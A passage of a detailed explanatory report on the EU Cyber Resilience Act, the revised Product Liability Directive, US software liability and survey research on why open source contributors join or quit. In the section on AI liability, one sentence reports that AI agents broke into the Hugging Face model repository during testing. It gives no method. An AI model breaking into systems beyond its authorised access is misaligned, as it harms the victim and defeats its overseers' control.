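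The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Under the guidance, a software version reaches the market when its maker first offers it, and later downloads of the same version do not count as new products. Security fixes are not normally substantial modifications. A company could therefore release a program in November 2027 and keep selling it for years under the old rules, as long as it made only minor changes.

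Stewards' reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, together with their other duties. Article 71 sets earlier start dates for Article 14, which places reporting duties on manufacturers, and for a separate chapter on the bodies that assess products. Stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 71 does not bring Article 24 forward. OpenSSF gives the same date for stewards, as does the law firm Hannes Snellman in its annotated text, *Art. 24 CRA*. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, mistakenly lists stewards with manufacturers among those who have had to report since September 2026. The error probably comes from recital 126, which gives the September date for "the reporting obligations" without separating manufacturers from stewards.

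Open source projects may still notice the change before then. OpenSSF expects that manufacturers will contact a project for information and help when they trace an exploited flaw to an open source component, although the manufacturer is still the one who must report it.

Article 15 also lets anyone, including a hobbyist, report a flaw voluntarily without taking on new obligations. The platform did not offer this option when it opened, according to OpenSSF. Fermigier found that manufacturers had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files.

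### Which standards and attestation schemes are missing?

The CRA's essential requirements are broad. For example, a product must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into detailed technical instructions. A product that conforms to a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal.

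On 13 September 2026, two days after reporting began, Fermigier found no such standard in the journal. The first European standard to support the CRA came out on 18 November. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to end of life, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation. The announcement does not mention a listing in the Official Journal. Without one, the standard is useful advice but creates no presumption of conformity.

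The timetable for the standards is tight. Cyberresilienceact.eu reports that the Commission requested about 41 standards and proposed in July 2026 to postpone several deadlines by two months. Even with the extension, the standards bodies had only until 31 October to finish those on secure development and vulnerability handling, and they had published neither by then. Standards for particular types of product are due by the end of December 2026, and the last general ones by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. Manufacturers can comply without the standards, but they have to decide for themselves what is good enough and be ready to defend that decision.

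Maintainers have more to gain from the attestation schemes in Article 25. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes for checking open source software against some or all of the CRA's requirements. Under recital 21, a manufacturer, a user or a public authority could start or pay for a check, so the developers would not have to. One assessment of curl could then help every company that builds curl into a product, and Stenberg might receive fewer questionnaires. However, Article 25 neither requires the Commission to create these programmes nor sets a deadline, and none existed in September 2026, according to Fermigier. Without one, each manufacturer must carry out its own checks.

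## Can the author of open source software be sued for damage?

In the EU and the United States, someone who gives away open source software outside a business is unlikely to have to pay for the damage it causes. The EU's law on defective products exempts such authors. American authors rely on their licences and on rules that judges developed mostly for other products.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs strict liability and replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, which the EU corrected in May. Products that reach the market before then stay under the 1985 law.

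### What makes software a defective product?

Under the new directive, software is a product, which lawyers used to dispute. This applies whether it runs on a device or on a remote server, and it includes AI systems. Information is not a product, so the directive excludes e-books and "the mere source code of software". Model weights published on their own are harder to classify, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until another program runs it. Courts will have to decide whether such weights are a product.

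A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A photo editor may be defective if it wipes the disk, but not merely because it crops badly. The court also considers cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. In the preamble, the European Union's lawmakers add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, and releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective.

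Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that could have fixed a dangerous vulnerability and didn't may therefore have to pay for the damage, even though the directive, unlike the CRA, doesn't require anyone to supply updates.

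### Which losses count, and how does a claimant prove them?

People can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Countries are not allowed to cap the total. The old €500 deductible for property damage also disappears, as Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant about to release his own app, points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

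The rule for data is stricter than the rule for objects. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and family can claim compensation for the laptop, but not for files used for both. Lawmakers made this distinction because they feared too many lawsuits. Even for files that qualify, there may be no material loss to compensate if the owner can restore them from a backup for free.

Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not count, although other laws may cover them. The exclusion of financial loss matters for AI agents, which can spend money on a user's behalf. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

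A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That is difficult when the evidence is on the manufacturer's computers, so a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents. If the manufacturer does not disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective.

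The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused the damage. In very complex cases, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Someone harmed by an AI system would not need to explain its inner workings to qualify for this help. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

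### How far does the open source exemption reach?

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes open source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Unlike the CRA's exemption, this one is in a binding article. According to the preamble, contributing code does not count as putting software on the market, and neither does uploading it to an open repository, unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. The directive does cover software supplied for a price or in return for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

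The directive lacks the CRA's detailed monetisation test, and the Commission wrote its generous guidance on donations for the CRA. A judge would probably consult the CRA anyway, since both laws depend on the meaning of "commercial activity". Still, the hobbyist who receives €4,000 a year in donations has less written reassurance about lawsuits under the directive than about fines under the CRA.

Businesses that give software away have more reason to be careful. Januschewsky would not rely on the exemption for a free tool on his company's website because he suspects, though he is not sure, that the business context matters more than the tool being free. His caution is sensible, since the directive treats supplying a product in the course of a commercial activity as putting it on the market, even if the product is free.

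Someone who gives away software under a licence that is not open source can't use Article 2(2), but has a similar defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, and only commercial supply counts as doing so. This could help a university that releases an AI model under a licence forbidding certain uses, but the university would have to prove that it did not supply the model commercially.

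### One claim, from the customer to the library's author

Suppose the photo storage device from the earlier example damages its owner's pictures without being attacked. The company releases an update with a new version of the hobbyist's free image library, and a bug in the library corrupts 6,000 family photographs. The owner has no backup and pays a recovery firm €900 to rescue most of them.

The owner sues the company and presents the scrambled files, the invoice and similar complaints from other customers. This evidence should be enough for the court to order the company to disclose its test records. Even without those records, the court would probably presume a defect, because a storage device that scrambles pictures in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned. Such a defect would also be expected to scramble pictures, so the owner does not have to trace the bug through the code.

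The company has few defences. It cannot blame the library's author, and it cannot argue that the device was fine when it left the factory, because the company supplied the update. It could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the bug, but courts would judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the company knew. If a user had already described the bug on the library's public page, this defence would almost certainly fail. The company pays the €900, and national law determines whether the owner also receives compensation for the distress of losing the remaining pictures.

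The owner has no claim against the hobbyist under the directive, because the hobbyist never placed the library on the market. The company can't use the directive to recover the compensation from her either, since it can recover only from others who are liable for the same damage. If the company were based outside the EU, the owner could also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU, or, if there were neither, the firm that stored and shipped the device. If all of them were bankrupt, the owner might get no compensation, but the hobbyist still wouldn't be liable under the directive.

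If she instead runs a business and sells the company the library for €2,000 a year, she is the manufacturer of a defective component. The owner can then demand the full €900 from either her or the company. If the company pays, it can try to recover the money from her.

If her business is small, she can have the company agree in the contract not to seek reimbursement from her, although the owner can still sue her. She is also not liable if she proves that the device's design or the company's instructions caused the defect, for example an instruction to remove a safety check.

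Even so, selling the library exposes her to strict liability, which she didn't have before and which has no cap. If the same bug damaged the pictures of 10,000 owners at €900 each, the claims would total €9 million, while the contract is worth €2,000 a year. She would need insurance, a higher price or a customer willing to sign the waiver.

Someone could sue a developer for negligence under national law, whether she sells her software library or gives it away. The claim would be difficult to win, but the open source exemption does not rule it out.

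### Are the member states ready?

A directive works through national laws, which EU countries must pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

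Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October. The law keeps the exemption for non-commercial open source, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, so the old rules may decide the first cases in countries that do this late. This should not hurt volunteers, because the 1985 directive already excused producers who acted neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of a business.

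The national laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, and that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in complex cases. But countries may depart from the directive only where it allows them to, so none may drop the open source exemption.

### The AI law that the Commission withdrew

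In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

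Several members of the European Parliament want liability rules for AI to be considered again. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these members believe neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Hugging Face cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. A model that is still being tested may also not have reached the EU market, which would put it outside the directive. The victim can still sue for negligence, but without the directive's rules that make it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a new law that covers testing and development.

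Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replies that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly imposes regulatory duties, and a fine would not pay to repair a victim's systems, so her argument is stronger for preventing harm than for compensating victims.

This dispute affects open source authors because the Product Liability Directive's exemption does not block negligence claims. If lawmakers made such claims easier to bring over AI without including a similar exemption, volunteers could face more risk from the new law than from the directive.

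### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for defective software. State law governs most claims, and anyone suing an author over free code would face several obstacles.

The licence gives an open source author some protection, since American courts often enforce software disclaimers, especially between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company bid $1.95 million too little for a project because of a bug in its estimating software. Washington State's Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited the company's compensation to what it had paid for the software. If courts will protect a vendor that charged for its product, an author who charged nothing has a good chance of being protected too.

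The owner of the photo device never accepted the library's licence and would have to sue in tort. In tort cases, the economic loss rule usually prevents claimants from recovering purely financial losses if nobody was hurt and no property other than the product was damaged. The US Supreme Court applied a version of the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which concerned ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. States have their own versions and exceptions. The rule matters a great deal for software because most failures waste time and money without injuring anyone. Courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property, so the owner's €900 claim might fail in an American court even against the device maker.

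Strict liability also depends on whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but allows for other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a foundation that had developed a tool for predicting whether defendants would commit crimes if released before trial. The court reasoned that the tool was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. In May 2025, by contrast, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

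The Florida decision was an early ruling by a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Even if they all followed it, the change would mainly affect companies, because strict product liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products. A hobbyist who publishes code is not in that business. A negligence claim would still be possible in theory, as in Europe.

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 proposed working with Congress on a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that met set conditions for developing and maintaining their software securely would get a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits. The strategy placed responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, and explicitly not on the open source developer whose component ends up in a commercial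 product. The EU divides responsibility in much the same way in the CRA and the directive.

The American version never became law. The Biden administration planned a symposium of legal experts on possible approaches, but left office in January 2025 without legislation. President Trump then moved towards lighter regulation. In June 2025 he removed a requirement Biden had ordered that January for the government's software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development. This was a condition for selling to the government rather than a liability rule, but it was one of the few ways the federal government was pressing software companies to take more responsibility. Members of Congress have since proposed liability bills for AI. American open source authors still have no statutory exemption like the European one, but Congress also never created the broader software liability that would have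 increased their need for one.

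## Why do people contribute to open source, and why do they stop?

Opponents of the CRA's first draft predicted that fear of the law would make programmers withhold their code. Whether that is plausible depends on what programmers gain from contributing, since those who gain a lot will accept more risk than those who barely find it worth their time.

### What a contributor might gain

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers contribute when the benefits exceed the costs. Some benefits are immediate, such as a wage or a program that does what the programmer needs. Others come later. Employers can read public code and see who wrote it, so good work can help a programmer get hired. Contributors also review each other's code, which improves skills that employers pay for.

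Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, compared this account with psychologists' work on intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake. Programming can be absorbing when a task is hard enough to be interesting but not so hard as to cause anxiety. Employees often have to take whatever task comes next, but open source contributors can choose one that suits them. Others contribute out of duty, either to give something back after years of using free software or because they believe source code should be open.

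People with these different motives would probably respond differently to legal risk. A wage can compensate someone for tedious paperwork, but the same paperwork may spoil the fun for a hobbyist. Someone who only needs a bug fixed can repair a private copy and get most of the benefit with almost no legal exposure, but then others don't get the fix.

### What contributors say about their motives

In 2001 and 2002, Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, a website that hosted open source code. Developers could choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. About 59% needed the software, for work or something else, 45% found the code intellectually stimulating to write, and 41% wanted to improve their skills. A third believed that source code should be open, and 29% felt an obligation because they used open source software themselves.

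In Lakhani and Wolf's survey of open source contributors, only 11% chose reputation among other open source developers as a reason for contributing, and 17.5% chose professional status. This fits poorly with the theory that people contribute mainly to advertise themselves, although some respondents may not have wanted to admit to that motive. Of the factors the survey measured, feeling creative had the strongest association with longer hours, about twice as strong as being paid or liking the team.

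The Linux Foundation and Harvard University ran a larger survey, the 2020 FOSS (free and open source software) Contributor Survey. TFiR's *Top 3 Motivations For Open Source Contributors Are Non-Monetary* reports that the three most common motives were unrelated to money. But 56% of the 1,196 respondents considered their open source work important in getting their current job, and 55% thought it had raised their pay or otherwise improved their prospects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). A career benefit can make contributing worthwhile even for someone who would not name it as a reason.

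Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, repeated questions from three surveys of the early 2000s to see what had changed. In the summer of 2020 they asked 242 contributors how far they agreed with 21 possible reasons for contributing. Learning had the most agreement, at 93%. On average, 91% agreed with the statements about fun and 28% with those about pay, and 67% agreed that they wanted to improve their career opportunities.

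Gerosa and colleagues compared rankings rather than percentages because the older surveys had asked their questions in different ways. Counting only the reasons both surveys covered, reputation rose from tenth place in Lakhani and Wolf's survey to fifth. Needing the software for work fell from third to seventh. Learning and intellectual stimulation stayed near the top. Some of the change may be due to differences in who answered, because Lakhani and Wolf emailed developers listed on SourceForge, while Gerosa and colleagues recruited largely through social media and their own contacts.

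People's motives also change after they join. In Gerosa and colleagues' open-ended survey questions, 29% gave their own need for the software as a reason to start, but only 22% gave it as a reason to continue. The share citing fun rose from 9% to 19%. Experienced contributors mentioned pay and helping others more often than novices did, and their careers less often. A rule that made open source less enjoyable could therefore drive away people who first came only to fix a bug.

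### How many of them are paid?

Estimates of the paid share vary widely, partly because researchers count payment differently. The newest detailed survey of maintainers comes from Tidelift (2024), a company that pays maintainers to keep their projects secure and sells the results of that work to businesses. As in 2023, 60% of respondents called themselves unpaid hobbyists. Most of these wanted to be paid, but 16% of all respondents were unpaid and did not want money. Sovereign Tech, a German public body that funds open source infrastructure, also surveyed maintainers in 2024, and only a third of its respondents received nothing. The share for the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey comes from a summary by the news site LinuxSecurity.

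| Survey | Carried out | Respondents | Share receiving some pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhani and Wolf | 2001–2002 | 684 developers | 13% directly, or about 40% including those whose supervisors knew they did this work on the job |
| FOSS Contributor Survey | 2020 | 1,196 contributors | Over half |
| Gerosa and colleagues | 2020 | 242 contributors | About 39%, including 12% who were mostly unpaid |
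| Tidelift | 2024 | More than 400 maintainers | 40% |
| Sovereign Tech | 2024 | Over 500 maintainers | About two thirds, including 30% who earned too little to live on |

These figures do not show a trend. Lakhani and Wolf's result triples when it includes people who contributed during working hours with a supervisor's knowledge. The two maintainer surveys from 2024 disagree, probably because they reached different people. But every survey found many paid and many unpaid contributors, so a legal risk that affects the two groups differently could change who does the work.

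### How contributors see security work

Much of what the CRA requires is security work. Contributors in the 2020 survey spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security and had little desire to spend more, according to TFiR. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation concluded that projects needed better security "without overburdening contributors".

Maintainers report spending a larger share of their time on security. Grams (2024), in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security*, written for Tidelift, gives the average share as 4% in 2021 and 11% in 2024. Tidelift offered fewer categories of work in 2024, which may explain some of the rise. Grams also mentions growing demands from corporate users and from security companies that report possible flaws.

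In 2024, paid maintainers spent 13% of their time on security and unpaid ones 10%. But Tidelift found that 66% of paid maintainers had a plan for handling reports of security flaws, compared with 43% of unpaid ones. Tidelift presents this as evidence that paying maintainers improves security. That is plausible, but paying maintainers is Tidelift's business, and 19% of the respondents received income from the company. Another possible explanation is that companies prefer to pay for projects that are already well run.

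### Why maintainers leave

Many people stop contributing once the software meets their needs. Shah (2006), in *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms*, found that most participants in two software communities left at that point, while a small group stayed. Projects can also reach a natural end. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) asked developers why they had stopped maintaining their projects. Among the answers, 17 developers considered the project finished, 21 considered it obsolete, 30 had lost interest, 30 cited a stronger competitor and 27 lacked time.

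People also stop contributing when their lives change. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) summarises research by Miller and colleagues, who found that people left for reasons including a new job, too little support from peers and trouble with the project's tools. According to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, maintainers in an earlier Tidelift survey who had quit or considered quitting a project most often blamed competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), and 38% said that the pay did not make the work worthwhile.

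About 22% of maintainers in that survey had quit a project and 36% had considered it. Heise's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports similar figures for 2024, with 22% having quit and 38% considering it. Because thinking about leaving is common regardless of what lawmakers do, people could easily blame a new law for departures that would have happened anyway.

Maintainers' workload has probably grown since then. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more proposed changes for maintainers to review, while many projects have no reliable funding. The effect on burnout is hard to measure. According to *BurnRiSc* (2026), there is no reliable way to detect burnout from a project's public records, so researchers still have to recruit maintainers for surveys or interviews.

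An open source project can survive its maintainer's departure. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. The core developers had abandoned 315 of them, but new developers took over 128 of those, usually because they used the software themselves. A widely used library therefore has some protection against losing its author, although almost 60% of the abandoned projects were not taken over.

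### A simple rule for deciding whether to contribute

Lerner and Tirole's argument can be extended to include the law. A person contributes if:

enjoyment + learning + reputation + pay > effort + compliance work + expected legal loss

Effort is what the contributor's time would be worth to them if they spent it on something else. Expected legal loss is the contributor's estimate of the chance of a claim, multiplied by what the claim would cost. Duty and the contributor's own need for the software also belong on the left, but the example below leaves them out for simplicity.

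All the numbers in the example are invented. The volunteer maintains a library for 100 hours a year and values her free time at €20 an hour. The employee spends 1,000 hours a year on a similar project and could earn €38 an hour elsewhere. Each believes there is a 1% chance every year of a claim costing €50,000.

| Yearly value (invented) | Volunteer | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | €1,500 | €3,000 |
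| Learning | €500 | €1,000 |
| Reputation | €300 | €1,000 |
| Pay | €0 | €40,000 |
| Effort | −€2,000 | −€38,000 |
| Compliance work | €0 | €0 |
| **Surplus before legal risk** | **€300** | **€7,000** |
| Expected legal loss | −€500 | −€500 |
| **Final result** | **−€200: stops** | **€6,500: continues** |

The volunteer stops once she thinks the yearly chance of a claim is above 0.6%, while the employee would continue until it reached 14%. In practice the employee is probably safer still, because the employer would often pay the claim. But the employer makes a similar calculation and may forbid its staff to contribute. The Linux Foundation reports that about 17% of respondents to the 2020 survey said their company's policy on contributing was unclear.

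Paperwork could also lead the volunteer to stop contributing, even without any threat of a lawsuit. Her €300 surplus covers only 15 hours of paperwork, so a few long questionnaires from companies could use up the surplus. The employee would fill them in during paid hours.

Whether someone continues depends on the size of their surplus, and pay is only one source of it. If the volunteer valued her enjoyment at €5,000 instead of €1,500, she would continue despite the 1% risk. An employee who was already close to resigning might stop because of the same risk. Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing €50,000 is also no worse than a certain bill of €500. Many people would consider it worse, especially if €50,000 is all their savings.

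Because the rule depends on perceived risk, a mistaken belief about liability can stop someone from contributing as effectively as real liability. A hobbyist who has read that accepting a tip could make her liable for a stranger's product may stop contributing, even though the CRA and the Product Liability Directive both exempt her. Clear guidance could bring her back without reducing victims' compensation.

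Quitting also protects her less than the table suggests, because copies of her library stay in use and someone could still sue over a version she has already published. She avoids only the risk from later versions. Legal risk might therefore discourage people from publishing new projects more than from maintaining old ones. That effect would be harder to notice, because an unpublished project leaves no public record.

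### Can money or penalties replace goodwill?

The rule assumes that its terms are independent, so that adding €100 of pay does not change enjoyment. Research on motivation crowding challenges this assumption. Crowding occurs when a payment or penalty reduces people's willingness to do something for its own sake or for others.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The fine seems to have led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teacher.

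Something similar could happen in open source. A maintainer who answers a company's questions as a favour might start to see the same work as a badly paid job if the company sends her €50. If a law treated her as a supplier, she might do what it required and stop doing favours. But the comparison with the CRA's fines is weak, because the day-care fine was small and applied to every late parent, while the CRA's fines are large and do not apply to volunteers.

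The evidence from open source does not show that pay reduces enjoyment. Lakhani and Wolf found no significant difference between paid contributors and volunteers in how much feeling creative affected the hours they worked. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined results from 41 studies of open source and similar projects, such as citizen science. People who were paid or cared about money reported slightly more enjoyment than others, with a correlation of 0.21 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

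This doesn't rule out crowding, because companies may hire people who already enjoy the work. A better test would follow the same people before and after someone starts paying them. GitHub Sponsors, which has let users donate to individual developers since 2019, makes this possible. Shimada, Xiao and Hata (2022), in *GitHub Sponsors*, found that sponsored developers were more active than others, but active developers are also more likely to attract sponsors. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) tracked activity over time and found only a short-term effect from sponsorship, followed by a slight long-term decrease. Crowding could explain the decrease, but so could the loss of interest that many maintainers who never had a sponsor also report.

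Donations also differ from a salary, which gives people time to contribute. In Omidmand and Nosratabadi's analysis, effort correlated more strongly with actually being paid (0.34) than with expecting or wanting money (0.17), which fits the idea that pay works partly by freeing up working hours.

### Stated motives are a poor measure of legal fear

The decision rule helps show how a small risk could matter, but the surveys cannot provide the numbers it needs. Lakhani and Wolf asked people why they contributed, not how much legal risk they would accept, and so did Gerosa and colleagues. Someone who programs for fun might ignore the law or quit after one threatening letter. Surveys of current contributors also miss people who have stayed away because they fear legal trouble.

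Even for the motives they do cover, surveys predict behaviour badly. Lakhani and Wolf's statistical model, which included creativity and pay, explained only 18% of the variation in the hours people spent on a project. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that enjoyment, altruism and identification with a community had a combined correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with the effort they made. For reputation, career and pay, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.32 and 0.28. This difference between the two groups of motives is uncertain because it depends partly on one study with an unusually high correlation.

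For volunteers who contribute out of enjoyment or belonging, stated plans may be the least reliable guide to what they will do. If so, there is reason for some scepticism about both threats to withdraw code and promises to keep contributing whatever the law says. A more reliable test would compare how much developers contributed before and after a change in the law, ideally alongside similar developers whom the change did not affect.

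## Has the Cyber Resilience Act changed how much people contribute?

So far there is much more evidence of confusion about the Act than of people leaving open source. Most of the evidence comes from the Linux Foundation, which surveyed developers and companies in January 2025 and January 2026.

### What volunteers told the Linux Foundation

*2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports answers from 843 people, whom the foundation recruited from its subscribers, partner communities and social media. After some general questions about the CRA, respondents could answer questions for their own role. Among them were 109 non-commercial open source developers, whom the law's exemption is supposed to protect. In the 2025 survey, 126 of the 685 respondents answered the questions for such developers.

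| Question to non-commercial developers | Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the CRA apply to your contributions? | Yes, I may be affected | 17% | 13% |
| | Possibly, I'm not sure | 59% | 61% |
| | No | 24% | 27% |
| Does it make you reconsider contributing? | No, I'll continue as usual | 58% | 58% |
| | I'm concerned, but continuing for now | 25% | 22% |
| | I'm thinking about reducing or stopping | 5% | 6% |
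| | Don't know | 16% | 15% |
| Would clarification make you more confident? | Yes | 75% | 59% |
| | It depends on the guidance | 20% | 36% |
| | No | 6% | 6% |

In 2026, only 27% of respondents said the CRA does not apply to their contributions, which is the correct answer for almost everyone surveyed. Yet just 6%, or six or seven people, were thinking about reducing or stopping their contributions, compared with six people a year earlier. Even if the foundation had picked its respondents at random, this result would be compatible with a true share of about 3% to 12%.

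Only the answers to the last question changed clearly. The share who expected clear information to reassure them fell from 75% to 59%, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Lawson nonetheless writes that the need for clarity was as acute in 2026 as in 2025. Her appendix fits a different reading, that more developers wanted to see the guidance before deciding whether to trust it. The drop could also reflect different kinds of people answering each year.

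The survey closed before the Commission published its draft guidance in March 2026 and the final version in July, so it can't show whether the guidance's lenient treatment of donations reassured anyone. A third survey in January 2027 could test this.

People who had already quit, or who had never been involved with the Linux Foundation, were also less likely to answer. And 66% of all respondents had little or no familiarity with the CRA, up from 62% in 2025. Developers can't be put off by a law they haven't heard of, so worry could grow as more of them learn about the CRA, or shrink if they learn about the exemption. The foundation publishes the raw answers, so researchers could check whether better-informed developers are less worried.

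The Linux Foundation also has an interest in the results. It campaigned against the early drafts and supports projects as a steward, and Lawson's recommendations include more funding for stewards and wider use of the foundation's own training. The foundation therefore has some reason to present developers as alarmed, which makes the low figure for planned departures easier to believe. It has just as much reason to conclude that guidance and money would solve the problem, so that conclusion deserves more caution.

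CNLL, an association of open source businesses, ran a smaller French survey with the consultancy inno³ on how ready such businesses and their community were for the Act. inno³'s *CRA and Open Source* reports that 70 people responded and only half of them finished. Asked to rate their preparation from 1 to 10, 41% chose 4 or lower and 20% chose 8 or higher. Their main worries were the cost of compliance for small organisations and the line between a volunteer and a commercial supplier. The results do not show whether anyone contributed less, but they suggest that the dispute over "commercial activity" continued after the Act's text was final, even among people who follow the law closely enough to answer a survey about it.

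### Compliance requests to people who owe nothing

A law can take up a maintainer's time without giving him any duties. In July 2025, a company emailed Daniel Stenberg about curl, saying it was assessing "third-party software vendors". It thanked him for his "continued partnership", though he was a stranger to the company. Stenberg guessed in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request* that answering would take a few hours of his spare time. He did not name the company because he still hoped to do business with it, but he began counting such requests, with this as the first.

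He could reply with a sales pitch because a firm called wolfSSL sells commercial support for curl. He directed the company to wolfSSL, and later advertised "fully CRA compliant curl versions" to manufacturers on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The CRA may therefore become a source of income for curl.

Someone who maintains a small library usually has no company behind her. She is free to delete such requests, and the danger is that she doesn't know this. According to OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers*, people who maintain unmonetised projects "don't have to do anything at all because of the CRA", so a link to that page would be a sufficient reply.

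Stenberg expected many more requests, and there is reason to think he is right. In January 2026 only 34% of manufacturers regularly assessed the security practices of the projects they used, according to Lawson, and only 32% kept a list of software components for every product. The rest have until December 2027 to start checking, and sending maintainers a mass email is an easy way to begin.

### Wait, patch, contribute or pay

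When someone finds a flaw in a free component, a manufacturer can wait for the project to fix it, patch its own copy, or use a version that another company supports for a fee. Waiting was the most common choice in Lawson's survey, where 51% of 219 manufacturers usually relied on the project, up from 46% a year earlier. The share that patched the component themselves rose from 20% to 23%, and the share that used a supported version fell from 9% to 5%. Changes this small could be due to chance, but they don't show a large shift to paid support.

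Internal patches help other users only if the company passes them on. Of the manufacturers the foundation asked about this, 19% said they already contributed security fixes upstream, 22% planned to do so once the CRA applied, 20% did not plan to, and 39% didn't know. (Lawson's main text describes 59% as uncertain, but this includes the 20% who did not plan to contribute.) Once the duty to share fixes applies, that 20% will have to share any fixes they write.

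More fixes from companies would not necessarily reduce the work of volunteers, because someone has to review them. A tested patch saves the maintainer time, but a careless one can take longer to check than to rewrite. Lawson argues that companies should contribute, citing a correlation of 0.57 between the number of organisations contributing to a project and its security score. This correlation is fairly strong, but well-run projects probably attract more companies in the first place.

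The best figures on financial support come from a survey that was not about the CRA. *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026) surveyed 567 organisations on how they supported open source. The most common forms of financial support were sponsoring events (35%) and joining foundations (32%). Money spent in these ways may not reach the people who maintain small libraries.

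Some companies might instead give a project to a foundation. Giant Swarm's *The CRA's unexpected effect on open source*, an opinion piece by a software vendor, describes a firm that does this because it finds compliance burdensome. The foundation then governs the software in the open, and the firm could keep using and improving it. The piece warns that the firm would still be legally responsible for whatever it sells. If many companies did this, the CRA would increase the amount of open source software and the number of projects that foundations have to support.

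### What the $258,000 estimate assumes

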